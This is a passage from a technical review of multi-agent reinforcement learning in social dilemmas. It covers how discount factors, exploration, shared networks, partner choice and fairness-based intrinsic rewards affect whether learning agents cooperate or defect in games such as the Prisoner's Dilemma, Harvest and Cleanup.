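Agents that valued future rewards more defected more. In Gathering, this is probably because the shooter gives up apples now to get more later, as in the calculation above. When apples were very plentiful, even patient agents did not learn to shoot. The same effect of valuing the future appeared in Wolfpack, but Leibo and colleagues do not explain it.

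A higher discount factor gives more weight to later rewards, so its effect on cooperation depends on what follows defection. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, tit-for-tat retaliates against defection, so cooperating with it is the better strategy only if the discount factor is high enough. In Gathering, defection gives an agent a period alone with the apples, so a higher discount factor makes defection more attractive.

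An agent's memory is the stored experience on which its network trains. By default, each agent kept its latest 100,000 steps (100 episodes), while the larger memory held a million steps. A larger memory gives an agent more experience of its co-player's policy. In Gathering, this helped agents dodge the beam more than aim it, and in Wolfpack, it helped the wolves coordinate.

Network size matters because of the difference in skill described earlier. The harder policy is attacking in Gathering and hunting together in Wolfpack, and in both games the larger network made the harder policy more common. Two agents with small networks may therefore leave each other alone in Gathering only because they have not learned to attack.

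Later work has studied how much experience goes into each update, as distinct from the size of the memory. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed Q-learners that average over a batch of experiences before each update. The random fluctuations in learning shrink with the square root of the batch size. In a Stag Hunt that started from mutual defection, smaller batches led to cooperation sooner, because a run of lucky rounds could push the learners out of defection. Noise can also push them back, but learners that explore rarely switch to cooperation more often than back to defection when R + S > T + P. With the Stag Hunt payoffs given earlier, the two sums are equal, so noise would favour neither outcome.

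### Twelve agents in one orchard

Agents in the commons game can destroy the apple supply, whereas apples in Gathering return however greedily the players collect them. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017) put twelve independent deep Q-learners in a large open orchard, where one hit from the beam removed an agent for 25 steps. An agent training alone on a small map had learned to harvest sustainably, so the learning method could produce restraint. The group of twelve went through three phases.

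The first phase lasted until about episode 900. The agents wandered at random and ate whatever apples they came across, so the orchard stayed full. They found no benefit in firing the beam and soon stopped using it. Total reward was close to the highest it would reach, even though the agents had barely learned anything.

The harvest then collapsed because the agents had learned to head for the densest patches and strip them quickly, which left the apples no time to grow back. At the worst point, they collected less than half as many apples per episode as they had when acting at random. In one recorded episode from this phase, the orchard was bare after about 500 steps.

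The recovery began around episode 1,500. With so few apples left, removing a rival now made a noticeable difference to what an agent could collect, and the agents learned to use the beam again, first when apples were very scarce and later when there were more of them. As hits increased, total reward and sustainability rose again and eventually slightly exceeded their original levels. Because the hits took agents out of play, fewer were harvesting at any moment and the apples had time to regrow. Keeping a third of the twelve agents out of play would take 160 hits in a 1,000-step episode. When the researchers disabled the beam, the trained agents used up the orchard much more often.

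In another run, only one of the twelve agents could fire. It learned to patrol a small part of the map and drive the others out. It kept a healthy stock of apples there, while the other eleven shared the rest of the map and used up its apples. The armed agent earned more than any of them typically did.

The researchers also gave all twelve agents the beam on maps with walled regions. The easier a region was to defend, the more unequal the rewards became. On a map where each region had one entrance, the first agent to learn to exclude others took most of the reward for a long time, but the others eventually caught up. When one region also grew apples faster, the others never caught up. On maps with several entrances or no walls, learning to exclude others first brought no lasting advantage.

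### Does the recovery count as cooperation?

The recovered group looks cooperative when measured by total reward and sustainability, and its behaviour is arguably a solution. According to the 2017 commons study, fishing communities have divided their waters into territories, and people playing a similar game in the laboratory have done the same. The owner of a territory has a reason to let the stock regrow because nobody else will take it.

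The recovery is best described as a sustainable outcome produced by defecting agents. An agent with a territory left apples on the trees because it would be the one to eat those that grew back, just as an agent alone in the orchard would. Conservation would mean giving up a gain to preserve something shared, and the agent did not share its territory. Where all the agents could fire the beam, they did so to get more apples for themselves, and the regrowth was a side effect. The Schelling diagram for this game showed that, by late training, each agent also did better by using the beam.

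Geng and colleagues found conditions under which learners can preserve a shared resource without driving anyone away. In their model, k players decide whether to contribute to a common pool. The game multiplies contributions by r₁ while the environment is healthy and by a smaller number r₂ once it has degraded, and then divides the result equally. Each defector raises the chance of degradation, and the environment recovers only after a round in which everyone contributes. Contributing in both states is stable for learners when

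k < r₁ + γ(r₁ − r₂)

provided that γ(r₁ − r₂) is at least 1. With r₁ = 3, r₂ = 1.5 and γ = 0.99, this holds for groups of up to four. For twelve players, r₁ would have to be nearly 7. The game is far simpler than the orchard, but the formula suggests that the size of the group can decide the outcome even when the rules and the learners stay the same.

### A proof that Q-learners can reach cooperation

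The collapse of the commons fits the usual claim that independent learners defect. Wolfe and Plotkin draw a similar conclusion from earlier simulations of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which several kinds of learning agents often failed to cooperate. However, Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023) proved in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that ordinary Q-learning can lead from permanent defection to cooperation. They studied two players that remember one round and choose their moves from the same table of values.

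With the running payoffs and a discount factor of 0.9, defecting together forever is worth 10 and cooperating together forever is worth 30. Suppose the players begin by defecting in every situation, but the table contains optimistic estimates for cooperating: 15 after a round of mutual defection and 25 after a round of mutual cooperation.

Both players defect, and the estimated value of defecting after mutual defection falls towards 10. When it drops below 15, both players switch to cooperating after mutual defection. They still defect after mutual cooperation, so they alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. The estimated value of defecting after mutual cooperation then falls towards 19.5, the value of alternating from a round of mutual defection onwards. When it drops below 25, both players start to cooperate after mutual cooperation too, which means they have learned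 win-stay lose-shift. They now earn 3 in every round, and the estimated value of cooperating after mutual cooperation climbs from 25 towards 30, so they have no reason to change again.

The proof requires the first optimistic estimate to lie between 10 and 19.5 and the second between 19.5 and 30. The discount factor must be above (T − R)/(R − P), which is 1/2 here. If the players also explore, they still reach cooperation with high probability if the exploration and learning rates are small enough. In simulations, none of the 100 runs with an exploration rate of 0.2 cooperated. Bertrand and colleagues also trained a deep Q-network, first against a random co-player and then against itself, and it too moved from always-defect to win-stay lose-shift.

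The shared table is the main limitation, because it makes both players switch together. If an agent with its own table began cooperating alone after mutual defection, it would earn 0, and its optimistic estimate of cooperation's value would fall before its co-player followed. Bertrand and colleagues acknowledge that their proof depends on self-play. They cite simulations in which two separate learners kept changing strategy but still played win-stay lose-shift most of the time.

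The 2026 analysis by Geng and colleagues covers learners with separate tables. If cooperating costs the player c and gives the co-player b, win-stay lose-shift is stable when the discount factor γ exceeds c/(b − c). In the running example, where c is 1 and b is 3, this threshold is again 1/2. A strategy that cooperates only after mutual cooperation needs a discount factor of just 1/3, but a single exploratory defection ends its cooperation, and it can become unstable when players are patient and explore little. Stability means only that learners near a strategy tend to return to it, but in the simulations, learners that started out defecting also reached win-stay lose-shift.

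### Learning rates, discount factors and time

Other studies have mapped the settings at which simple Q-learners cooperate. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes one such map for two players with an exploration rate of 0.01. Cooperation was high when the learning rate was low and the discount factor was high, and there was still some cooperation when both were low. Elsewhere the players defected completely. Near the edges of the high-cooperation region, one player could earn noticeably more than the other even though both used the same settings.

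A low learning rate helps cooperation because one bad round then changes an estimate only slightly. With a high rate, a single exploratory defection can erase the effect of many cooperative rounds. *Evolution of cooperation in the public goods game with Q-learning* (2024) found the same pattern in groups. *Emergence of cooperation* (2026) found that, among agents with reputations, raising the learning rate weakened cooperation and raising the discount factor strengthened it.

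These maps depend on the payoffs. The map in the review uses R = 1, T = 1.2, S = −0.2 and P = 0, so a cooperator gives up a sixth of what its partner gains, compared with a third in the running example. In *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning* (2024), only mutual cooperation was stable when the dilemma strength was 0.1, and only mutual defection when it was 0.4. At 0.2 and 0.3 both were stable, and the starting values determined which one the learners reached. In *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Schaefer (2022) could predict from the game's parameters whether pairs of Q-learners would learn to cooperate.

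Whether agents appear to cooperate or defect can also depend on when a researcher observes them. In the simulations in *Learned Collusion* (2023), two Q-learners defect for a long time, until both happen to try cooperating at the same time. A cooperative phase follows, then a disorganised one, and eventually the players return to defecting.

Many earlier studies avoided this problem by letting exploration fade to zero, so learning settled on one strategy. Meylahn and Schäfer note the objection that cooperation found this way may be a product of the fading schedule. Their learners never stopped exploring. A formula based on the stability of the strategies predicted where cooperation would still prevail, with an accuracy score (macro F1) of 0.85 to 0.95 out of 1.

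All of this evidence comes from matrix games in which a player can tell exactly what its co-player did. It shows that independent learners don't always defect, but not that they would cooperate in an orchard game such as Cleanup. In Kong and colleagues' 2024 Cleanup experiments, ordinary selfish learners still earned almost nothing.

### Exploration and shared networks

Agents learn to exploit others by trying different actions, so too little exploration can produce cooperation that is only an artifact of training. Geng and colleagues demonstrate this in the single-round game, where defection is always the better move. If the exploration rate is below 1 − √(c/b), which is 0.42 for the payoffs in the running example, learners that start with sufficiently optimistic estimates can settle into cooperating most of the time because they try defection too rarely to correct those estimates. The effect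 disappears once they explore more.

Random moves can also make agents look cooperative. Mangold, Fernandes and Vainstein (2025), in *Dilution, Diffusion and Symbiosis in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma with Reinforcement Learning*, placed Q-learners on a grid where each observed only its own last move and payoff. Cooperation was low on a full grid and rose as the researchers left more squares empty. When only a tenth of the squares are occupied, about two thirds of the agents have no neighbours. Both moves earn these agents nothing, so they choose at random and cooperate half the time.

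Real cooperation can also break down when agents explore too much. In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Weng and Lee (2026) trained 900 agents on a grid, each playing the Prisoner's Dilemma with its four neighbours. The agents shared one Q-network, a common way to save computation, and each saw only its own last move and those of its neighbours. Weng and Lee varied how randomly the agents acted during training, then switched learning off and measured cooperation over 5,000 steps, repeating each setting 30 times.

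Cooperation was high when the agents had explored little, even with payoffs that favoured defection. It fell steadily as exploration increased, and further when the temptation to defect was stronger. The network's training remained stable and its value estimates stayed within bounds, but the gap between the estimates for cooperating and defecting shrank almost to zero. Weng and Lee attribute this to the network having to learn from 900 agents in different situations whose behaviour kept changing.

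Weng and Lee tested the explanation in two ways. First, they divided the agents into ten groups of 90, each with its own network. Under heavy exploration, cooperation then stayed above the chosen threshold at somewhat harsher payoffs. Splitting the network therefore made cooperation less sensitive to exploration, but the groups cooperated much less overall, so their threshold had to be set at 15 per cent, compared with 55 per cent for the single network. A shared network may support cooperation in the same way as the shared table in the proof, by changing all the agents' behaviour together.

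The second test gave stronger support. Weng and Lee gave each agent two extra inputs, the current level of exploration and the progress of training. With both inputs, cooperation no longer fell as exploration increased, but with only the level of exploration, cooperation under heavy exploration was even lower than with neither. Without this information, an agent that sees a neighbour defect cannot tell whether the neighbour has settled on defecting or is a cooperator making a random move.

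The pattern of contacts mattered too. In a "small-world" network, where some links connect distant agents, cooperation was low at every level of exploration.

### Changing partners

Gradient learners in fixed pairs usually end up defecting, as in the 2017 experiments by Foerster and colleagues. Merrill and McAvoy (2025), in *Population-based learning in simple stochastic games*, found that the same kind of selfish learner can recover if its partner keeps changing. They trained populations of 50 agents whose strategies depended on the previous round. In one condition each agent kept the same partner throughout, and in the other each agent was assigned a random partner after every update.

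In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, agents in fixed pairs began defecting almost immediately and never returned to cooperating. Agents with changing partners also moved towards defection at first, but later learned to cooperate. The same happened in a simplified Coin Game and in a game where moderate generosity was better for the group than full generosity. In a fourth game, where repeated mutual defection damaged the environment, even fixed pairs cooperated about two thirds of the time, and agents with changing partners cooperated fully. The results held when agents estimated their gradients from play rather than calculating them exactly, but learning took longer.

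Merrill and McAvoy trace the reversal to forgiving agents, which often cooperate after a co-player has defected. By update 20,000, most of the population used extortionate strategies, which punish defectors but also sometimes defect against cooperators. When two extortionate agents met, each pushed the other further towards defection. A forgiving agent lost points to an extortionate one in the short run, but their encounters made it more profitable for the extortionate agent to learn to cooperate. A fixed pair stuck in mutual defection never meets a forgiving agent. By update 100,000, most of the population had become forgiving.

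The effect depends on having enough agents and enough variation in their starting strategies, but not too much. Populations of about ten or more regularly reached cooperation, while smaller ones mostly defected. Populations of neural networks reliably recovered cooperation if many agents started with extreme strategies, but often failed to if most started near the middle. When strategies were stored as simple tables, too many extreme starting strategies hindered cooperation, because an agent that almost never changes its move gets very little signal to learn from.

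Earlier studies had concluded that random partners lead to defection. Merrill and McAvoy suggest that those studies found this because they used Q-learning, single-round encounters or short training. Their result also differs from Wolfe and Plotkin's, in which populations with equal learning rates defected unless random noise led them to cooperate. Chance meetings among only 50 agents may create such noise. The two studies also used different payoffs, and Merrill and McAvoy's agents could consider their own last move.

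### Settings to vary before blaming the game

A researcher who finds defection in one set of training runs can make these changes before concluding that the game produces it:

- Train a single agent alone. If it also exhausts the resource, the cause is a lack of skill or patience, and competition is not needed to explain the result.
- Make the resource scarcer and more plentiful, change how long a hit removes a rival, and run one version with the beam disabled.
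- Change the number of agents, since a group of four may sustain a resource that a group of twelve destroys.
- Try at least two discount factors, such as 0.9 and 0.99, together with several learning rates. Their effects depend on each other and on the payoffs.
- Try a small and a large network. If defection appears only with one of them, the result may reflect which policy is easier to learn.
- Let agents observe what their co-players did last. Without that information they cannot learn to reciprocate.
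- Vary exploration during training, then measure behaviour with exploration switched off or very low. Compare the result with what random choices would give.
- Give each agent its own network as well as trying a shared one.
- Start from different policies and value estimates, including optimistic ones, and let learning rates differ between agents.
- Compare fixed partners with random ones, in a population of at least ten.
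- Keep training after behaviour seems to have settled, and report the whole curve. The twelve agents in the commons game would have looked peaceful at episode 500, ruinous at episode 1,200 and sustainable but violent at episode 3,000.

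## Mixing conservative and selfish agents in one population

A conservative agent can do well among agents like itself and badly among defectors. Its performance in a mixed population depends on how often it meets each kind and how it responds to defection. If the strategies are fixed, the payoffs given earlier are enough to work out which agents earn more.

### How many conditional cooperators are enough

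Suppose a large population contains only tit-for-tat players and permanent defectors. They meet at random and play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as before and a discount factor γ of 0.9. Multiplying a discounted total by 1 − γ, or 0.1, gives an average per round. The totals of 30, 13 and 9 from the earlier example become 3, 1.3 and 0.9, and two defectors who meet earn 1 each.

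| | Against tit-for-tat | Against always-defect |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat earns | 3 | 0.9 |
| Always-defect earns | 1.3 | 1 |

If tit-for-tat players make up a share x of the population, they earn 3x + 0.9(1 − x) on average, and defectors earn 1.3x + 1(1 − x). Tit-for-tat earns more when

1.7x > 0.1(1 − x), or x > 1/18

Conditional cooperators do better than defectors once they exceed about 5.6 per cent of the population. The threshold is low because tit-for-tat earns 0.1 less per round than a defector would against a defector, but 1.7 more against a tit-for-tat player. For other discount factors γ, the threshold is (1 − γ)/(2γ), which is about 0.5 per cent when γ is 0.99, 50 per cent when γ is 0.5, and 100 per cent when γ is 1/3.

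If unconditional cooperators replace the tit-for-tat players, there is no such threshold. The cooperators earn 3x and the defectors earn 4x + 1(1 − x) = 3x + 1, so the defectors are one point ahead whatever the value of x.

With all three strategies present, unconditional cooperators can do better than defectors only while tit-for-tat players make up more than 37 per cent of the population (10/27), because unconditional cooperators depend on others to retaliate for them. As noted earlier, learners among reciprocators may stop retaliating, and if enough of them do, defectors will again do better.

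### Making an agent conservative with an added reward

Tit-for-tat is hard to apply in an orchard, so researchers usually create conservative agents by changing what the agents learn to maximise. They add an intrinsic reward, a term that the designer computes from the agents' scores, to the reward from the game. The learning method stays the same. (Wolfe and Plotkin, by contrast, kept every agent selfish and changed only the composition of the population.)

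The simplest addition is a share of the co-player's reward. In the single-round Prisoner's Dilemma, raising the probability of cooperating changes an agent's own payoff at rate −1 and its co-player's at rate +3. If the agent counts the co-player's payoff with weight w, its gradient is

3w − 1

so it learns to cooperate when w is above 1/3. But this gradient does not depend on what the co-player does. The agent becomes an unconditional cooperator, which is the kind that always earns less than the defectors it meets.

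Inequity aversion is an alternative that compares rewards. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed it as a model of human behaviour, and Hughes and colleagues adapted it for learning agents in 2018. In a group of N agents, agent i maximises

Uᵢ = rᵢ − [α/(N − 1)] Σⱼ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − [β/(N − 1)] Σⱼ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

where the sums run over the other agents. The α term is a penalty for being behind others, and the β term is a penalty for being ahead of them. Hughes and colleagues loosely call these envy and guilt.

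With the running payoffs, an agent that defects against a cooperator gets 4 while the cooperator gets 0, so guilt reduces the defector's reward to 4 − 4β. Mutual cooperation gives each agent 3, so a guilt weight β above 1/4 makes cooperating the better response to a cooperator. Guilt does not make the agent cooperate with a defector, because it would then get less than the defector. The game is then in effect a Stag Hunt, in which two guilty agents may learn to cooperate or to defect depending on where they start.

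Envy alone makes this game worse because it adds 4α to fear and leaves greed unchanged. Fear rises because a cooperator that meets a defector is now penalized for the payoff gap on top of receiving a low payoff. An envious agent can help the group only if it has another way to close the gap, such as fining the agent that is ahead.

In a grid game the formula needs one more step. Agents pick apples at different moments, so on any single time step an agent that has just eaten looks rich and everyone else looks poor. Hughes and colleagues therefore compare smoothed rewards, which they update on every step:

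eⱼ(t) = γλ eⱼ(t − 1) + rⱼ(t)

The researcher chooses λ. If γλ were 0.9, an apple would count as 1 when eaten and as 0.35 ten steps later. The envy and guilt terms use these running totals instead of single-step rewards, and each agent can observe everyone's total. The best results came from α = 5 and β = 0.05.

### Envy in Harvest, guilt in Cleanup

Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five in both games, where agents could fine one another. Ordinary selfish learners did badly in both.

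In Harvest, envy worked much better than guilt, and one envious agent in a group of five was enough to improve the outcome. That agent fined the others when they over-harvested, which gave them an immediate reason to stop. The group ate more apples and kept harvesting for longer, but it lost a large part of the gain to fines. When all five agents were guilty, the improvement was small. Hughes and colleagues suggest that guilt is a noisy signal in Harvest because who is ahead depends on where the apples are.

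In Cleanup the result was reversed. Groups of five guilty agents found a solution in which two of them regularly cleaned large amounts of waste. Cleaning is the quickest way for a guilty agent to reduce its penalty, because it makes more apples grow for the others. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) likewise describes an aversion to being ahead as making an agent share the work. Envy did not help, because an envious agent can fine a free-rider, but the fine does not make cleaning more attractive.

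Guilt worked only when most of the group had it. A simplified argument by Hughes and colleagues indicates why. Suppose that in the short run defecting earns d and cooperating earns a smaller amount c, and that a share x of a large group cooperates. A guilty defector is ahead of the average by (d − c)x, so its reward falls to d − β(d − c)x. That is less than c only when

βx > 1

With a guilt weight of 2, half of the group must already be cooperating before a guilty agent does better by cooperating too. The experiments could use a much smaller weight, probably because smoothing makes a reward gap count on many successive steps. In Cleanup, the first behaviour that agents learn produces enough cooperators to pass this threshold, but in Harvest it does not. Selfish members lower the share of cooperators and have no guilt penalty, and Hughes and colleagues describe the guilty agents as "quite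 exploitable".

Hughes and colleagues also tested delaying the added reward until some time after the behaviour that caused it. The delay removed the benefit of guilt in Cleanup. In Harvest, envy led to effective policing only when the penalty coincided with over-harvesting. The damage from defection appears long after the act, when an agent can no longer easily connect the two, but the gap in rewards appears immediately and gives agents an early warning. Inequity aversion therefore helped partly by making the game easier to learn, not only by changing which outcomes the agents preferred.

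Envy does not by itself make an agent conservative. In a two-player test, one agent started with twice as many apples as the other, and the poorer agent could press a button that removed the richer agent's uneaten apples. Envious agents pressed it, although they gained no apples. In another test, guilty agents pressed a button to give away apples from their own supply. Selfish agents had no reason to press the button in either test, and did not.

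### Varying how much agents care about others

In those experiments an agent either had an aversion or lacked it. *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* varied the strength of the preference in 2020, using a measure from social psychology called social value orientation. The measure treats the division of rewards as an angle,

θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

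An angle of 0° means that the agent gets everything, 45° that it gets as much as the others do on average, and 90° that the others get everything. Each agent has a target angle θ*, and it maximises

rᵢ − w |θ* − θ|

where w sets the strength of the preference. The rewards in the angle are smoothed in the same way as for inequity aversion.

The researchers trained populations of 30 agents in Cleanup and a version of Harvest with separate patches, drawing five agents at random for each episode. In some populations, all the agents had the same target. In others, the targets varied around a mean, with a standard deviation between 5.6° and 11.3°.

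| Population | Harvest: total reward | Harvest: equality | Cleanup: total reward | Cleanup: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0° (selfish) | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All at 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All at 90° (altruistic) | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Varied, mean 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Varied, mean 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

Populations of pure altruists earned a lot but divided it very unequally. Every agent wanted the others to have the apples, but some agents still had to eat them, so most specialised in serving the group and a few in collecting the reward. The varied populations with a mean of 75° avoided this split, and in Cleanup they earned more than three times as much as the altruists.

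The study also compared the median agent's reward, which falls when a few agents take most of the apples. In Harvest it was 27.8 in varied populations and 15.8 in uniform ones, and in Cleanup it was 14.4 and 4.2. The researchers credit the variety, but the two kinds of population also differed in their mean targets. The uniform populations had targets of 0°, 45° and 90°, while the varied ones had means of 15°, 30°, 45°, 60° and 75°. Variety made little difference at 45°, the only mean they shared. Both kinds of population earned almost nothing there in Cleanup, and the gap in Harvest was smaller than the spread between runs. A uniform population at 75° might have done as well as the varied one with that mean. Among the varied populations, a wider spread of targets went with higher median rewards in Harvest when the mean was high, but Cleanup showed no significant effect of this kind.

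The successful populations also contained almost no selfish agents, because a target of 0° is more than six standard deviations from their mean of 75°. Their members varied in how altruistic they were. In Harvest, agents with higher targets spared more of the last apples and kept farther apart, which spread the harvest over more patches. In Cleanup, they removed more waste and tended to leave for the river while apples were still in view. Populations with a mean of 15°, which did contain nearly selfish agents, did no better than fully selfish ones in either game.

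Altruism and fairness can also be combined in one agent, as in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026).

### When fairness rewards encourage defection

Inequity aversion and a target of 45° both treat a gap in rewards as a sign that an agent has defected. This is reasonable when all agents have the same opportunities. In 2026, *Fairness over Equality* tested both methods in the unequal version of Harvest described earlier, where five agents earn 0.5 points per apple and five earn 1.5.

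With inequity aversion, the low-reward agents stopped moving. They fell behind whatever they did, and the penalty for being behind outweighed what they could earn from apples. The high-reward agents took the remaining apples.

With social value orientation, the low-reward agents attacked the high-reward ones. Both types fired the beam about equally often, but the high-reward agents spent more time out of the game, so the low-reward agents must have been targeting them. The added reward was meant to produce conservative agents, but it gave them a motive to defect. It rises when the gap between agents' rewards narrows, and removing a richer agent narrows that gap even if the richer agent has been harvesting carefully.

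The remedy in *Fairness over Equality* is to compare each agent with its own record. Before computing the social term, it rescales an agent's smoothed reward e to

(e − eₘᵢₙ) / (eₘₐₓ − eₘᵢₙ)

where eₘᵢₙ and eₘₐₓ are the lowest and highest values that the agent has had so far in the episode. An agent that earns 0.5 per apple and one that earns 1.5 then get the same score for the same behaviour. The method also lets the designer give a stronger social term to agents whose actions have larger effects.

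With these changes, the low-reward agents stopped singling out the high-reward ones, and the group kept harvesting for longer. In an unequal version of the Coin Game, purely selfish agents picked up every coin they could and earned about zero on average. Ordinary inequity aversion produced some cooperation, and the revised version led both agents to collect only their own coins. The rescaling may work poorly when defectors have exploited an agent since the start of the episode, because the agent's best score so far is low and it can appear to be doing well by its own standard.

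Both methods also require agents to know one another's rewards, which is often not possible in practice. In *Fairness over Equality*, agents within sight of each other exchange this information, including what they last heard about agents elsewhere. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* aims to remove the need to observe others' rewards.

### Sixteen agents with nine kinds of reward

None of these experiments let agents choose their partners. In *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) gave agents that choice in a population of both prosocial and antisocial agents. The agents played the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used throughout this report.

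Each population had 16 Q-learners. In every episode, each agent saw every other agent's last move and chose a partner. The two then played a single round, and each could take account of the other's last move. Agents used one neural network to choose partners and a second to choose whether to cooperate. They picked a random partner 10 per cent of the time and a random move 5 per cent of the time. Training lasted 30,000 episodes, and Tennant and colleagues averaged the results over 20 runs.

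The agents had nine kinds of reward. All but the selfish agents learned only from the reward in the table, so their own payoff affected their learning only where it appears in the reward formula.

| Type | Reward from each game | Antisocial counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | its own payoff | none |
| Utilitarian | the sum of both payoffs | minus the sum |
| Rule-following ("deontological") | −5 for defecting against a partner that last cooperated, otherwise 0 | +5 for the same act |
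| Equality | 1 − (difference between the payoffs / their sum) | difference / sum |
| Kindness | 5 for cooperating | 5 for defecting ("aggression") |

Each of the nine populations had eight agents of one type, the majority, and one agent of each other type.

Cooperation was highest in the populations with a utilitarian or kind majority, at about 70 per cent by the end. With a kind majority, it reached that level early, fell to about 60 per cent around episode 9,000 and then recovered. With a utilitarian majority, it stayed near 60 per cent for the first 10,000 episodes before rising. Cooperation was lowest when the majority tried to minimise the sum of the payoffs, because mutual defection produces the smallest sum.

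In both of those populations, ten of the sixteen agents were utilitarian, kind or rule-following, so their rewards favoured cooperation from the start. The 70 per cent therefore does not show that conservative agents converted the rest.

Selfish agents learned to defect most of the time in most populations, and ended up cooperating only slightly more than random moves would produce. With a utilitarian majority they cooperated more at first, but this fell to about 10 per cent in the second half of training. The exception was the population with an equality-seeking majority, where the selfish agent cooperated nearly 40 per cent of the time. The equality-seeking agents themselves cooperated only about 40 per cent of the time, because mutual defection gives both players equal payoffs, just as mutual cooperation does. One possible reason for their influence is that an agent that wants equal payoffs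 does best by matching its partner's move, which would make it roughly a reciprocator.

In the population with a rule-following majority, the rule-following agents soon learned to cooperate almost always, but cooperation across the whole population was only about 60 per cent. They preferred two antisocial agents as partners, the aggressive agent and the one that minimised the sum of payoffs, and both repeatedly defected against them. The rule-following agents earned the lowest payoffs of any type, while the two antisocial agents earned especially high payoffs in this population.

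The reward explains the choice of partner. A rule-following agent can never score above 0, and it loses 5 points whenever it defects against a partner that cooperated last time. Because it moves at random 5 per cent of the time, it defects by accident in about one game in 40. It therefore loses an average of 5/40, or 0.125, points per game with a cooperative partner, but nothing with a partner that always defects. The reward does not include the agent's own payoff from the game, so being exploited does not lower its score, and it scores highest with a partner that always defects.

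Tennant and colleagues describe the rule as a norm of conditional cooperation, but it covers only half of tit-for-tat. It forbids defecting against cooperators but gives no reward for defecting against defectors or avoiding them. The agents that learned from it were close to unconditional cooperators, and they sought out agents that would exploit them. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) defines an agent as robust against exploitation if it stops cooperating when it has evidence that the other agent is uncooperative. Nothing in the rule would teach an agent to do this.

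### What selfish learners learn from diverse partners

Selfish agents might still learn to tell cooperators from defectors if they train in a varied population. Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, using spatial versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt. Two players walk around a map and collect green resources, which stand for cooperation, and red ones, which stand for defection. When one player hits the other with a beam, both receive payoffs that depend on the mix of resources each has collected. They then start collecting again, so they meet several times in an episode.

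For each game, the researchers first trained four agents with social value orientations of −15°, 0°, 60° and 75°. (A negative angle means that an agent gains when others lose.) Here the angle simply weights the two rewards:

own reward × cos θ + average reward of the others × sin θ

The four agents learned clearly different behaviour, whereas four selfish agents trained in the same way all learned similar behaviour. The researchers then froze the varied agents and trained a new, selfish agent against them.

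The new agent's behavior depended on the game. In Stag Hunt, it tended to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. In Chicken, it did the reverse, cooperating with defectors and defecting against cooperators. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it defected against everyone. Its partners there either cooperated or defected regardless of what it did, and defecting is the best reply to both, so it exploited the conservative agents instead of cooperating with them.

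The payoffs help to explain why none of the partners reciprocated. This Prisoner's Dilemma had T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. In a single round, an agent that gives its co-player's reward weight w prefers to cooperate with a cooperator when 3 + 3w > 5, which requires w > 2/3. It prefers to cooperate with a defector when 5w > 1 + w, which requires only w > 1/4. Any weight high enough to make it cooperate with a cooperator therefore also makes it cooperate with a defector, so no weight produces reciprocation. At 60° and 75°, the weights are 1.7 and 3.7, and the agent prefers to cooperate with either kind of co-player. At −15° and 0°, it prefers to defect against either.

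This left the new agent badly prepared for other partners. Madhushani and colleagues tested it with unfamiliar co-players, including several versions of tit-for-tat. They scored agents from 0 for the worst in each test to 1 for the best. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the new agent averaged 0.74, compared with 0.78 for an agent trained only against selfish partners and 1 for agents trained directly on each test. In Stag Hunt, where varied partners had taught the new agent to respond to how they played, it scored 0.88 and the agent trained with selfish partners scored 0.86. In Chicken, its conditional behaviour did not help, and it scored 0.70 to the other agent's 0.75.

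### A game in which cooperators outperform selfish members

Conservative agents can do better than selfish ones if they can choose which agents to cooperate with. Gemp, McKee and colleagues (2022), in *D3C*, showed this for agents that learn how much to take account of one another's results. Each agent has a loss, the negative of its reward, and a set of weights that divides this loss among all the agents without changing the total. Each agent learns to reduce the combined losses assigned to it. At the start, each agent keeps 99 per cent of its own loss. It occasionally tries slightly different weights. If its loss then increases, it moves its weights in the opposite direction, and otherwise it leaves them unchanged.

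The proof concerns a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player chooses a separate level of cooperation towards every other player, from 0 upwards. With two players, a player's loss is

(own cooperation)² + (1 − co-player's cooperation)²

Two selfish players choose 0 and lose 1 each, while two players that minimise their joint loss choose 1/2 and lose 0.5 each. With more players, each player also loses when the others cooperate among themselves.

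Suppose that m of the n players are selfish and never cooperate. The remaining k = n − m players use D3C. They learn to cooperate at level 1/k with one another and at level 0 with the selfish players. Each cooperator's loss is then

m + (k − 1)²/k

and each selfish player loses more than n − 1. In a group of ten with five selfish members, the cooperators lose 8.2 each and the selfish players 9.8. If all ten were selfish, everyone would lose 9. Two cooperators are enough to do better than the selfish players, whatever the size of the group.

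The result depends on players being able to treat each co-player differently. If the five cooperators had to cooperate at the same level, 1/5, with everybody, their loss would rise to 9.2 and the selfish players' loss would fall to 8.8, reversing the ranking. A player in this game can withhold cooperation from one defector without hurting anyone else. In Harvest, by contrast, an apple left on a tree is available to whoever gets there first, and in Cleanup, a clean river helps apples grow throughout the orchard.

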